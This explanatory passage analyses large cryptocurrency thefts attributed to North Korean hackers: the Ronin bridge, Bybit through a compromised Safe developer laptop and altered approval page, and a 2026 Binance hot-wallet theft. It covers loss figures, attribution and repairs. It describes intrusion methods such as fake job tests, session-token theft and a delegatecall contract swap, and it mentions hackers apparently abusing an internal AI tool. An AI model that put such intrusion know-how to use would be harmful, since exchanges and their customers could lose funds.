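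An automatic check could have caught the theft much sooner. *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024) tested an accounting-based tool on more than three million past transactions on the Ronin bridge, and it flagged both of the thieves' withdrawals. The tool's designers already knew about the theft, but a withdrawal of 173,600 ether was conspicuous even without that knowledge.

Faster detection would not have reversed the transfers. When Sky Mavis disclosed the theft, most of the stolen funds were still at the thieves' address, where anyone could see them.

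### Why the published losses differ

Published figures for the theft run from $540 million to about $625 million, mostly because the price of ether rose between the theft and its discovery. According to *North Korea’s Lazarus Group Was Behind $540 Million Ronin Theft* (l33tdawg, 2022), the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic valued the theft at $540 million using the price at the time. That implies about $2,960 per ether. SiliconANGLE (2022) used the price on 29 March, about $3,400, and reported $615 million.

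The FBI's figure of $620 million is close to the value of the stolen funds on the day of disclosure, six days after the theft. Sources also disagree on the value on the day of the theft, 23 March, which Merkle Science's *Hack Track* (2022) put at $568 million. The amounts of ether and USDC are not in dispute.

### Naming North Korea

The US government named North Korea on 14 April, 22 days after the theft and 16 days after Sky Mavis disclosed it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which manages US sanctions lists, acted first. It added an Ethereum address to its existing entry for Lazarus Group, a step that TRM Labs' *North Korea’s Lazarus Group moves funds through Tornado Cash* describes as "low-key". Later that day, the FBI said its investigation had confirmed that Lazarus Group and APT38 were responsible (UPI, 2022). APT38 is the older name for the money-making team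 from which TraderTraitor grew.

Neither agency published much evidence. The entry in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* gives the address without explaining how officials connected it to North Korea, and the FBI stated its conclusion without explanation. CyberScoop's *Treasury updates Lazarus Group sanctions with digital currency address* reports that Chainalysis confirmed the address had received exactly the stolen amounts. That proves the address belonged to the thieves but doesn't identify them.

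Elliptic noted that the victim's location, the apparent use of social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) and the laundering method all resembled earlier Lazarus Group thefts, according to The Record's *US agency attributes $540 million Ronin hack to North Korean APT group*. On their own, these similarities are weak evidence that Lazarus was responsible, since many criminals trick employees. Elliptic was also commenting on an attribution that the government had already made.

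OFAC had listed three more addresses by 21 April, according to the Federal Register (2022), and on 6 May it added another four that the U.S. Treasury said Lazarus Group had used to launder the rest of the money. The Treasury did not name any individuals when it listed the first address. The accusation came much faster than in the Bangladesh Bank case, but without a detailed sworn statement like the one prosecutors published there, so outsiders have to take its central claim on trust.

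### Repairs

On the day it discovered the theft, Sky Mavis closed the bridge and raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. Two days later it replaced its own four validators. By the post-mortem in late April, Ronin had 11 validators, and Sky Mavis planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate and offered up to $1 million to anyone who reported a serious flaw.

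Sky Mavis first hoped to reopen the bridge by the end of April, but it took until 28 June, after one internal and two external audits. The new bridge had stricter rules for larger withdrawals:

| Withdrawal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Under $1 million | Signatures from 70% of validators |
| $1 million to $10 million | Signatures from 90% of validators |
| $10 million or more | Signatures from 90% of validators, a human check and a seven-day review |

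Both of the thieves' withdrawals would have fallen into the top tier, and the seven-day review is a day longer than Sky Mavis took to notice the theft. Thieves with enough keys could have split the money into smaller withdrawals, but the new bridge limited these to a combined $50 million a day. At that rate, they could still have taken about $300 million in the six days before Sky Mavis noticed.

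Ahmadvand and colleagues calculate how much a tighter withdrawal limit would have saved. If the bridge also has an emergency stop that the thieves cannot disable, they can take at most the starting allowance plus the refill rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop the bridge. With a $1 million allowance that refills at $1 million a day, the Ronin thieves would have taken at most $1.04 million if somebody had stopped the bridge within an hour, and at most $7 million if nobody had noticed for six days, as actually happened. A limit that tight would also have made the bridge useless to the customer who wanted to withdraw 5,000 ether.

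The withdrawal limits reduced the damage from a faulty update in August 2024. The update accidentally set the bridge's minimum voting weight to zero, so the contract accepted any signature, according to Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge*. Friendly hackers used the flaw to take about $12 million, which they returned. That was the most anyone could withdraw in a single transaction, according to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team.

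### Who paid

Sky Mavis promised to repay its users, and on 6 April it announced that it had raised $150 million in a round led by Binance to help do so. The missing ether fell into three parts, according to Ronin's reopening announcement.

| Ether | Whose it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 46,000 | Users who withdrew through Binance from 2 April | Axie Infinity and the founding team supplied the ether |
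| 71,600 | Other users | Sky Mavis replaced it |
| 56,000 | The Axie DAO's treasury | Nobody replaced it; the DAO was to vote on what to do if it was not recovered within two years |

Sky Mavis also replaced the 25.5 million USDC. It announced that all users had been "made whole", which was true of the number of tokens, but ether's price had collapsed while the bridge was closed. By late June, the stolen tokens were worth about $216.5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Axie-Infinity Developer to Reimburse Hack Victims, Restart Ronin* (2022). The fall made repayment far cheaper for Sky Mavis, but a player who had wanted to cash out ether in March got back well under half as many dollars.

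## A falsified approval screen at Bybit, 2025

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and two colleagues approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. Their approval gave hackers control of a wallet holding about $1.5 billion, which the hackers emptied within three minutes. Unlike the Ronin thieves, the hackers did not compromise the signing keys, and investigators found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's computers.

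Bybit operates from Dubai and is by some estimates the world's second-largest crypto exchange, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article. The exchange kept ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and periodically moved some to a hot wallet, whose keys are on internet-connected machines. The cold wallet was also multisignature, meaning it paid out only when a set number of key holders approved. It needed three of six possible signatures, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Bybit's staff managed it through Safe{Wallet}, a free web application from a supplier called Safe.

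Bybit hired the security companies Sygnia and Verichains to investigate, and by 26 February both had traced the attack to Safe. Safe brought in Mandiant, which examined a developer's laptop and Safe's cloud account. In March, Safe published their preliminary findings on how the hackers got in.

### Seventeen days at the supplier

On 4 February, a Safe developer's Mac was infected after the developer downloaded a project that posed as a stock-investment simulator. The project contacted a web domain that the hackers had registered only two days earlier. The developer was one of very few people with extensive access to Safe's systems, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

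Nobody has published how they persuaded the developer to download it. TraderTraitor hackers had previously approached a developer at a crypto exchange on Telegram and asked for help fixing a similar project. But Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction of the attack, lists both the messages and the platform used this time as unknown. The hackers removed their malware from the laptop and cleared its record of typed commands.

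The next day they entered Safe's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted its website. Safe's staff needed a second form of identification to log in, but the hackers got around this by copying session tokens, the temporary passes AWS issues after someone logs in. The tokens expire after 12 hours by default, according to Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution* (2025). A few hours after getting in, the hackers tried to register their own device as the second form of identification, which might have given them more lasting access. The attempt failed, so they probably had to keep taking fresh tokens from the laptop.

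They spent the next twelve days exploring the account, working during the developer's usual hours so that their activity would look normal. But they connected through a commercial privacy service, and their software reported its operating system as Kali Linux, which is designed for testing security by attacking it. Someone reviewing the developer's logins might have found that odd.

On 19 February, the hackers replaced one of the files that made up Safe's web application. The theft followed two days later, 17 days after they first broke in, compared with about a year at Bangladesh Bank. They spent all 17 days in Safe's systems, so Bybit's security staff had no intruder to find.

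TraderTraitor had exploited suppliers before. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says a TraderTraitor hacker posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and sent a fake pre-interview test to an employee of Ginco, which provided wallets to the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. In May 2024 the group used that employee's computer to alter DMM's transaction requests and stole $308 million. Two months later it robbed the Indian exchange WazirX, which used a supplier called Liminal. The monitoring team estimates that DMM, WazirX and Bybit lost at least $2 billion in total. Companies that depend on outside software, including AI developers, can be exposed through networks they do not control.

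### How three people signed the wrong request

A multisignature wallet protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because one person cannot move the money alone. It also protects against mistakes if each signer checks the request independently. If three signers each have a 10% chance of missing a forged request, the chance that all three independently miss it is 0.1%. But if they all rely on the same web page, a hacker who controls that page can deceive all three, so the extra signatures add very little protection.

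*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the altered page did this. When a Bybit signer pressed the button to approve a transfer, the code saved a copy of the genuine request, replaced it with a malicious one, and sent the replacement to the signer's wallet to be signed. Once it had the signature, it restored the genuine request, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer on the screen. The code inserted the same replacement each time, so the hackers collected three valid signatures on one malicious request. They could then submit it to the blockchain themselves, because Safe's contract accepts any request with enough signatures, whoever submits it.

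The malicious request did not move any money. A Safe wallet uses one contract to hold the assets and another to set the rules for spending them, including the requirement for several signatures. The first contract stores the address of the second, so anyone who can change that address can replace the rules.

The request used a delegatecall, which tells a contract to run another contract's code as though it were its own. The hackers had prepared a contract with a function named "transfer". Functions with that name usually send tokens, but this one instead replaced the stored address with the address of another contract they had written. This let them withdraw the wallet's assets without any signatures from Bybit.

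The hackers took 401,347 ether and smaller amounts of three tokens that represent ether, worth about $1.44 billion in total according to figures in Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Confirms $1.4 Billion Ethereum Hack, Blames 'Masked' Transaction*. The monitoring team counts $1.46 billion, and the FBI rounds the loss to $1.5 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time.

### What a separate device would have shown

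The signers had a second screen, on the hardware wallets that held their keys. These small devices, made by the company Ledger, sign requests without revealing the key to the computer. According to the security company BlockSec, the devices received the real request while the web page showed the false one.

The two requests differed in nearly every important field, as Rivas and colleagues' analysis shows:

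| Field | Ordinary transfer to the hot wallet | What the Bybit staff signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's hot wallet | A contract the hackers had created |
| Amount of ether | The sum Bybit wanted to move | Zero |
| Attached data | None | A coded instruction to run "transfer" |
| Operation type | 0 (ordinary call) | 1 (delegatecall) |

Whether a signer would have noticed depends on the device. Some hardware wallets display these fields, but others can't interpret the request and show only a string of characters. The user then has to approve it without knowing what it does, which is called blind signing. Rivas and colleagues did not know which kind of display the signers had. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, Chainalysis investigator Fierman said the signers had approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device.

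Even a careful signer could have made this mistake. The attached data was a long string of letters and digits, and the operation type was a single digit, "1". Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall on 14 January, when it moved some other tokens, so a signer who noticed the "1" might have remembered that and signed.

A better check would have been to calculate the fingerprint of the intended transfer, a short code derived from its contents, on a separate computer. The signers could then have compared it with the fingerprint on the hardware wallet and seen that the two did not match. Opening Safe's page on another machine would not have helped, because that machine would have loaded the same altered code and the same innocent-looking request. A simulation of the real request, which the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends, would have shown that no ether was going to the hot wallet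 and that the wallet's rules were about to change.

Banks in the European Union must already tie a customer's authentication code to a particular amount and payee, and the code becomes invalid if either changes. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a stricter version for cryptocurrency, in which independent signers work out what the exact request would do instead of relying on a display.

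Bybit and Safe had reason to expect this kind of deception. In October 2024, hackers stole $50 million from the lending platform Radiant Capital after infecting its signers' devices. According to Radiant's account, quoted by Netlas, Safe's interface displayed legitimate transactions while the devices signed malicious ones. WazirX had reported a similar mismatch in Liminal's interface three months earlier. The monitoring team attributes the Radiant theft to Citrine Sleet rather than TraderTraitor, so at least two North Korean groups were using the trick. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes all three thefts as part of a shift from attacking code to attacking the people and procedures around it. Auditors had examined Bybit's wallet contract, but nobody had audited the approval interface, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*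 (2026).

### Code written for one customer

Safe's customers held more than $100 billion in over seven million accounts, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*. Anyone who opened the web application during those two days could have received the altered file, but Sygnia found that its malicious code activated for only two wallet addresses, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). One was Bybit's, and the other probably belonged to the hackers, who may have used it for testing.

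The code, as published by Rivas and colleagues, altered only ordinary transfers and left more complicated requests alone. For two listed signers, it just reloaded the page. Netlas thinks this was meant to avoid detection, though nobody has explained why those two signers in particular would have been a danger.

The hackers passed up other large wallets and targeted only Bybit. Michael Lewellen of the security company Blockaid told DL News that the damage could have been far worse if they had targeted those wallets too (*Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*). But another victim might have noticed a theft, or a strange request, before Bybit made its next transfer. Limiting the attack to Bybit protected the largest theft they could be reasonably sure of completing.

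They also removed the code very quickly:

| Time on 21 February (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:13:35 | The malicious request gives the hackers control of the wallet |
| 14:15:13 | The hackers start restoring Safe's original files |
| 14:16:11 | The hackers move about 400,000 ether out of the wallet |

On Netlas' timeline, the hackers began cleaning up Safe's website almost a minute before they took most of the money. They no longer needed the altered page once they controlled the wallet, and leaving it up would only have helped investigators. DL News suggests they hoped to use the same method again.

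The clean-up hid the source of the attack for a few days. Schneier's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025) reports that Safe's first investigation found no unauthorised access to its systems. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) wrongly suggested that the hackers had compromised several signers' own devices. Copies that the hackers could not delete revealed that Safe's website had been altered. A public web archive had saved the page both before and after the change on 19 February, and Sygnia found the altered code in the browser files of every computer that Bybit had used to start or sign the transaction.

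All this is good evidence that the hackers cared about stealth before the theft. One alert employee at Safe could have stopped the operation at any time in those 17 days. After 14:16 on 21 February, the hackers had the ether at their own addresses and Bybit could not reverse the transfer, so discovery mattered much less.

### Half an hour to discovery

Zhou was at home in Singapore when he approved the transaction. Thirty minutes later, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether was gone. Zhou confirmed the theft publicly at 15:44 UTC, according to the news site Unlock Blockchain, about an hour and a half after the hackers took control. (Bybit (2025), in its first notice, said that it had detected the activity at about 12:30 UTC, but this must be a mistake, since the blockchain records the theft as happening later.)

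Bybit detected the theft much faster than Bangladesh Bank, which took a day and a half, or Sky Mavis, which took six days. That was still far too late, because the hackers needed only 156 seconds to take control of the wallet and move most of the ether. To prevent the theft, Bybit would have had to detect the false request before the third person signed it. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) criticises the company for having no real-time monitoring of how its staff approved transactions.

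### Five days to an official accusation

Private investigators were the first to accuse North Korea. By 3:40 p.m. in New York, less than seven hours after the theft, Blockworks was reporting that the tracing company Arkham had named Lazarus Group as the culprit.

The best public evidence came from ZachXBT, a pseudonymous private investigator who traces cryptocurrency. According to Netlas, on 22 February he connected the theft to earlier ones at three other exchanges, Phemex, BingX and Poloniex. Money from the Phemex theft had passed through one address on 20 February, and money from Bybit passed through it two days later. He found similar overlaps for the other two exchanges and eventually published more than 920 addresses linked to the Bybit theft.

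Anyone can check these overlaps, which makes them stronger evidence than an unexplained government statement. They do not show who the thieves worked for, so the accusation against North Korea depended on investigators having correctly identified the earlier thieves. The overlaps could also have come from a launderer who worked for more than one group of hackers. The monitoring team later attributed the Phemex and BingX thefts to TraderTraitor, which supports ZachXBT's conclusion, though the team's report omits much of its evidence.

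The FBI named North Korea as responsible for the theft on 26 February. It said the hackers were moving fast and had already converted some of the assets to bitcoin and other currencies, spread over thousands of addresses. It also asked exchanges, bridges and other companies to block transactions from the addresses it listed.

Most of the evidence from the break-in itself came out afterwards. Safe published its findings with Mandiant in March, attributing the attack to TraderTraitor because the group had used comparable methods and infrastructure before. Some of these clues are weak on their own, since anyone can subscribe to the same privacy service or download Kali Linux. The fake stock-trading project is more distinctive, though another group could have imitated it. The case is convincing mainly because the clues from Safe's systems and the money trail point to the same group.

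### How Bybit stayed open

Bybit held as much as $20 billion for its customers and lost about 7% of that amount in the theft. WazirX, by comparison, had lost 45% of its users' assets and had to stop normal operations, and DMM Bitcoin closed after its theft.

Bybit did not have enough ether on hand to cover the loss. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and more than $4 billion left the exchange, according to a CoinDesk report that the monitoring team cites. Zhou drew on the company's reserves and borrowed from other firms. Bitget, a rival exchange, lent 40,000 ether, worth roughly $100 million, without interest or collateral. Zhou said Bybit processed all the withdrawals within 12 hours.

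Bybit absorbed the loss itself, as its partners had frozen only about 3% of the stolen money by early March. It also offered bounties of 5% to whoever froze stolen funds and 5% to whoever helped trace them, according to SecurityWeek.

### What Safe and Bybit changed

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its passwords and keys. According to the research company Four Pillars, it also restricted outside access and improved its detection of malicious transactions. Safe announced a tool called Safe Utils to help users verify what they sign.

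The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its website and services. That may be true of the contracts, but the rest is hard to reconcile with the work of Rivas and colleagues, who infer that Safe's server had accepted genuine-looking requests with signatures that did not match them. Safe later added a check that rejects such mismatches. If that check had existed in February, it would probably have blocked this version of the attack at the first signature, though hackers who controlled the web page might have found another way to show the signers a false request.

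Within a month, Bybit had completed nine security audits and adopted more than 50 new measures, according to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025). Security experts now supervise the whole approval process. The company also moved to a system that divides the work of signing among several parties, and made more use of tamper-resistant hardware for its keys. The hackers never stole a key in the February theft, so supervising approvals addresses what went wrong more directly than better key protection.

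Bybit says it was following the industry's best practices at the time. Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, disagreed, saying Safe's product suited hobbyists better than an exchange with billions in deposits. Ledger sells a competing product to companies, so he had an interest in criticizing Safe's, but Zhou admitted he should have paid more attention to this part of Bybit's security.

The Wilson Center suggests that a delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to react. An ordinary delay of this kind might not have worked, because the request the executives signed was for a withdrawal of zero. Once it went through, the hackers' rules governed the wallet, and any delay in the old rules would have disappeared. To work, a delay would have had to cover changes to the rules as well as payments. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet contract that can send ether and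 tokens but cannot run code from arbitrary contracts. With that wallet, the hackers could still have tried to disguise a payment's destination, but the signers' devices could have shown the destination in readable form.

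## Twenty minutes of withdrawals at Binance, 2026

At 20:05 UTC on Thursday 29 October 2026, hackers began emptying Binance's hot wallets. They took about $6.3 billion, more than four times what Bybit lost, and most of it left in about 20 minutes. Binance noticed almost at once but needed four hours to shut the hackers out. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korea, and this one accounts for about half of the money.

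The Bybit hackers had to get three people to approve a false request. Binance's hot wallets paid out automatically, so the hackers there only had to send instructions to the software that signed the payments, without deceiving anyone that night.

Most of what is known about the break-in comes from Binance, which published a preliminary incident report on 3 November and hired a security company to check its findings. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes the report, and Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a post on a small cryptocurrency blog, gives the most detailed account of its timeline.

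### How much the hackers took

Published figures for the theft differ much less than those for Ronin. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) counts transfers on ten blockchains. The transfers were worth $6.36 billion when they were made and $6.23 billion when TRM reported them, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Binance first estimated $6.3 billion and later $6.34 billion. The FBI said only "more than $6 billion", which is consistent with all of these figures.

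The tracing company Elliptic mentions 11 blockchains instead of ten, but it was counting the ones the thieves used to move the money afterwards.

### A search result and a job interview

In June 2026, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. He used a search engine and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then the hackers knew his job and who worked with him.

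*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director contacted him through a real recruitment platform and mentioned his experience at Binance. A supposed human resources employee interviewed him first and shared personal social media posts to build rapport. Then, on a video call, the "chief executive" of a company that did not exist asked him to download a coding test onto his work computer.

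The test installed a malicious copy of part of a real developer tool and opened a connection to the hackers' server. Binance's security software did not detect it, and the hackers removed traces of the break-in.

On 20 October they used this computer to take over two more. One belonged to the engineer from June, whose new machine held a token (a digital pass) for deploying containers (self-contained packages of running software). The other belonged to a third wallet engineer. On 29 October the hackers signed in to the third engineer's computer, used the first engineer's credentials to deploy a container and ran a script that sent orders to Binance's signing service.

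The dwell time was about five months counting from the hackers' first access in June, but Binance had ended that access. The hackers' continuous access lasted between four and eight weeks, longer than at Safe but much shorter than at Bangladesh Bank.

When the June break-in was detected, the hackers lost one computer and one set of passwords. They kept what they had learned about the wallet team, and four months later they were back on the same engineer's machine. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts during 2026, including fake interviews, tampered browser extensions and fake video-conferencing software. The hackers needed only one attempt to succeed, and each failure probably didn't set them back much.

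Binance revised its account of the break-in as it investigated. Its *Security Incident Update*, published at 02:23 on 30 October, described one engineer's compromised laptop and reported no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key. On 31 October Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said investigators had found "additional points of breach". The incident report described three compromised computers belonging to engineers, not counting the one Binance had replaced in June.

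Teng said afterwards that the theft was not the result of "one mistake or one breach". That is fair, but a company that has lost $6 billion has reason to stress how sophisticated the attack was. A weakness in Binance's own design meant that one engineer's token was enough to put a container where it could send commands to the signing service.

### What AI had to do with it

AI comes up at several points in accounts of the theft, and the evidence for each is different.

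The June download tricked an engineer who wanted to install an AI tool. A tampered copy of any other popular program could have worked as well.

Binance also says the hackers used one of its internal AI tools on 20 October to get from one engineer's computer to the others. Onchain Diary points out that Binance did not explain how. Companies often let such tools read files and run commands, so the hackers may have used the tool to send instructions that the other computers would accept, but this is a guess. If it is right, the tool mattered because of its permissions, and the hackers could have done the same with an ordinary administration program.

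The idea that the hackers' own AI ran the operation has less support. Security experts have warned that North Korean groups may be using AI in crypto thefts, Constantin reports. But Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's findings do not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out this theft. The speed of the withdrawals is weak evidence of an autonomous AI, since an ordinary script can send thousands of payments. Greig reported that Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought the laundering that followed was probably automated under human supervision and not the work of an AI agent.

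### The withdrawals

TRM Labs traced the hackers' preparations on the blockchain to about 36 hours before the theft. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the hackers' main operator first received three small payments from Tornado Cash, a mixer that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The hackers prepared code aimed at two wallets and tested it on a third. The theft began four hours after the test.

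| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:05–20:09 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP to one address |
| 20:10 | Wallets on the Solana and Optimism blockchains begin to lose about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP |
| 20:20 | The hackers take over a bitcoin wallet and send themselves 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion |
| Later | A wallet on the Tron blockchain loses 612.7 million USDT, a token tied to the US dollar, and 46.4 million TRX |
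| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, goes through |
| 00:10 on 30 October | Binance cancels the hackers' control of its Ethereum wallet |

The first transfers totaled almost $400 million. Subtracting them, along with the bitcoin and the Tron tokens, from Binance's total leaves about $3.9 billion. Most of that probably left through the Ethereum wallet.

The hackers used a different method there. Normally, the owner of an Ethereum account must sign each transaction. A feature called EIP-7702, introduced in 2025, lets the owner sign an authorisation that gives a contract some of the account's powers. The hackers got the signing service to authorise their own contract, which could then move assets out of the wallet. The trick resembles the one at Bybit, where the false request also changed who could move money without moving any itself.

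Binance protected its wallet with multi-party computation, in which several machines hold pieces of a key and produce a signature together, so that nobody can steal the whole key from one place. Bybit adopted a similar system after its own theft. The system did not help Binance, because the machines signed the requests sent from the hackers' container. The company said it also slowed the response, because no single key could cancel the authorisation and staff had to work out a procedure during the theft.

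### Minutes to notice, hours to stop

Greig writes that the first large transfers alerted Binance and that it had begun investigating by the time the $1.4 billion in bitcoin left. That would mean Binance noticed within about 15 minutes, faster than any earlier victim. But the last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first.

An automatic limit on withdrawals would not have depended on anybody's reaction time, but it would have had to be generous because Binance's customers move a lot of money. In the nine and a half hours after withdrawals reopened, they took out $4.65 billion, or about $490 million an hour. If the wallets had started with an allowance of $500 million that refilled at $500 million an hour, the hackers could have taken about $670 million in the first 20 minutes and about $2.4 billion by 23:56. That is still more than Bybit lost, but well under half of what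 Binance lost. As at Bybit, the safeguard would also have had to cover changes in who controlled a wallet.

Binance says it has rebuilt or replaced the systems the hackers touched. It has also tightened controls on employees' devices and the wallet service, and expanded its use of AI to spot unusual behaviour. The wallet controls look the most important, because hackers who tried at least 58 times in a year will probably get into another employee's computer eventually.

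### Naming TraderTraitor

TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor for the theft within eight and a half hours of the first withdrawal. Its post is dated 29 October, and Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) was quoting it by 04:33 UTC on 30 October. TRM had "high confidence" in the attribution, citing intelligence from the blockchain and elsewhere. Chainalysis thought TraderTraitor was "likely" responsible, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

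Both companies were looking at the same public ledger, so their matching conclusions are not fully independent. TRM also said that several features of the attack matched earlier North Korean thefts, including Bybit, but this is weak evidence on its own. The details Binance published on 3 November support the attribution, because the fake recruiter and the infected coding test are familiar TraderTraitor methods.

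The FBI named North Korea on 31 October, sooner than it had after Ronin or Bybit, and listed addresses it said the hackers were using. North Korea denied involvement.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 29 October | Binance notices the transfers; the US Secret Service and cryptocurrency companies begin freezing assets within minutes |
| 30 October | Binance cancels the hackers' access, confirms the loss and announces that it has suspended deposits and withdrawals; the press reports TRM's attribution |
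| 31 October | The FBI names North Korea; Teng discloses the further breaches and the destruction of evidence |
| 1 November | Binance reopens deposits and withdrawals, though not for every token |
| 3 November | Binance publishes its incident report |
| 26 November | Binance says it has restored withdrawals, apart from interruptions on a few networks |

### Reopening and repayment

Binance promised in its first statement to cover all losses from company money and from SAFU, its emergency fund for customers. On 31 October it said it held enough of the stolen currencies to replace 90% of the missing assets, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). The figure rose to about 95% on 2 November and 98% on 4 November, as the company bought the less common tokens that it still lacked. (The incident report gives 98% as the figure for 31 October, which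 contradicts Binance's own update from that day.)

These percentages reflect assets that Binance replaced with its own money, not stolen assets that it recovered. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, but frozen assets do not automatically return to the company.

Binance closed withdrawals for a little over two days, whereas Bybit had kept them open. Binance had more reason to close them, because the hackers had been in its own systems and it had not yet found every computer they controlled. When it reopened on 1 November, customers withdrew $3.64 billion more than they deposited in the first nine and a half hours. Onchain Diary puts these net withdrawals at about 2% of $171 billion. If that total is what Binance held for its customers, the theft took less than 4% of it, compared with about 7% at Bybit.

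Some customers waited longer. *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026) reported that withdrawals of six tokens, including Litecoin, were still closed on 6 November and that Binance was aiming to restore them on 13 November. EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) reported the end of the closures on 26 November, four weeks after the theft.

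### Why the hackers destroyed their traces

Teng said on 31 October that the attacker had used "a self-destruct mechanism that destroyed tooling and traces as they went". This may have been meant to hide who they were, but they were identified within hours.

It probably could not have succeeded, because TRM relied at least partly on the blockchain, which no program on a Binance computer can erase. After Bybit, the hackers had good reason to expect that someone would name them within days. They may still have wanted to leave some doubt, or the mechanism may be a standard part of their malware, so it is weak evidence of how much North Korea minds being identified.

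A better explanation is that the hackers were protecting their methods. Binance's security software had missed the malware in the coding test. Once a security company has a copy of the malware, it can update its products to detect it, and other exchanges can search their computers for it. That would make further thefts harder for a team that robs several companies a year. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for stealing nearly $300 million from the crypto company KelpDAO in April 2026. Bitget, the exchange that had lent ether to Bybit, said North Korean hackers took more than $387 million from it in a theft reported that October. At Bangladesh Bank, the eraser never ran, and the surviving malware helped the FBI connect that theft to others.

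The mechanism may also have delayed the response. Binance took two days to disclose that more than one laptop was involved and five to publish the whole route. While the company was unsure which machines the hackers controlled, it could not be sure they were gone. That uncertainty would have helped hackers who hoped to steal more, but it did less to protect the money they already had, because other companies could trace it on the public ledger and freeze it without knowing how the hackers had got into Binance. On the night itself, the delay that Binance described came from difficulty cancelling the Ethereum authorisation, not from missing evidence.

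As at Bybit, the hackers had the most reason to hide before the theft, and the phrase "as they went" suggests that the mechanism was already working at that stage.

Enough evidence survived for Binance to reconstruct the fake interview, the stolen token and the script. Binance hasn't explained how the hackers used the internal AI tool. It may be withholding the method to prevent copying, or the evidence may be gone. If the evidence is gone, the hackers can use the same method again on a company that doesn't know what to look for.

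## Turning stolen cryptocurrency into money after the theft is public

Within a day of the Binance theft, anyone could look up online where the stolen coins had gone, but launderers were still moving them four weeks later. Stolen cryptocurrency keeps its value as long as somebody will accept it, so tracing it hurts the thief only if someone along the route is able and willing to block it.

### Who can freeze what

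Stablecoins, currency-linked tokens such as USDC and USDT, are the easiest stolen cryptocurrency to freeze, because the company that issues them controls the contract that records who owns them. The company can often blocklist a thief's address, which prevents the tokens there from being moved. Some issuers can also transfer frozen tokens to someone else without the holder's consent, as The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) explains.

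Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in a wallet whose keys the thief holds. They can be frozen once he deposits them with a company such as an exchange, which controls the coins in its customers' accounts. In April 2022, Binance locked 86 accounts and recovered $5.8 million of the stolen Ronin money from them.

Exchanges do not always catch such deposits. Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won* reports that stolen ether worth about 1.3 trillion won (roughly $900 million), probably from Bybit, ended up in five Binance accounts after someone swapped it for bitcoin. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, also found that $900 million, probably the same money, had reached Binance accounts from a platform North Korean hackers were using. The head of the tracing company ChainArgos inferred the link to Bybit from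 the timing, arguing that nothing else could explain so much trading. Nobody has confirmed who owned the accounts.

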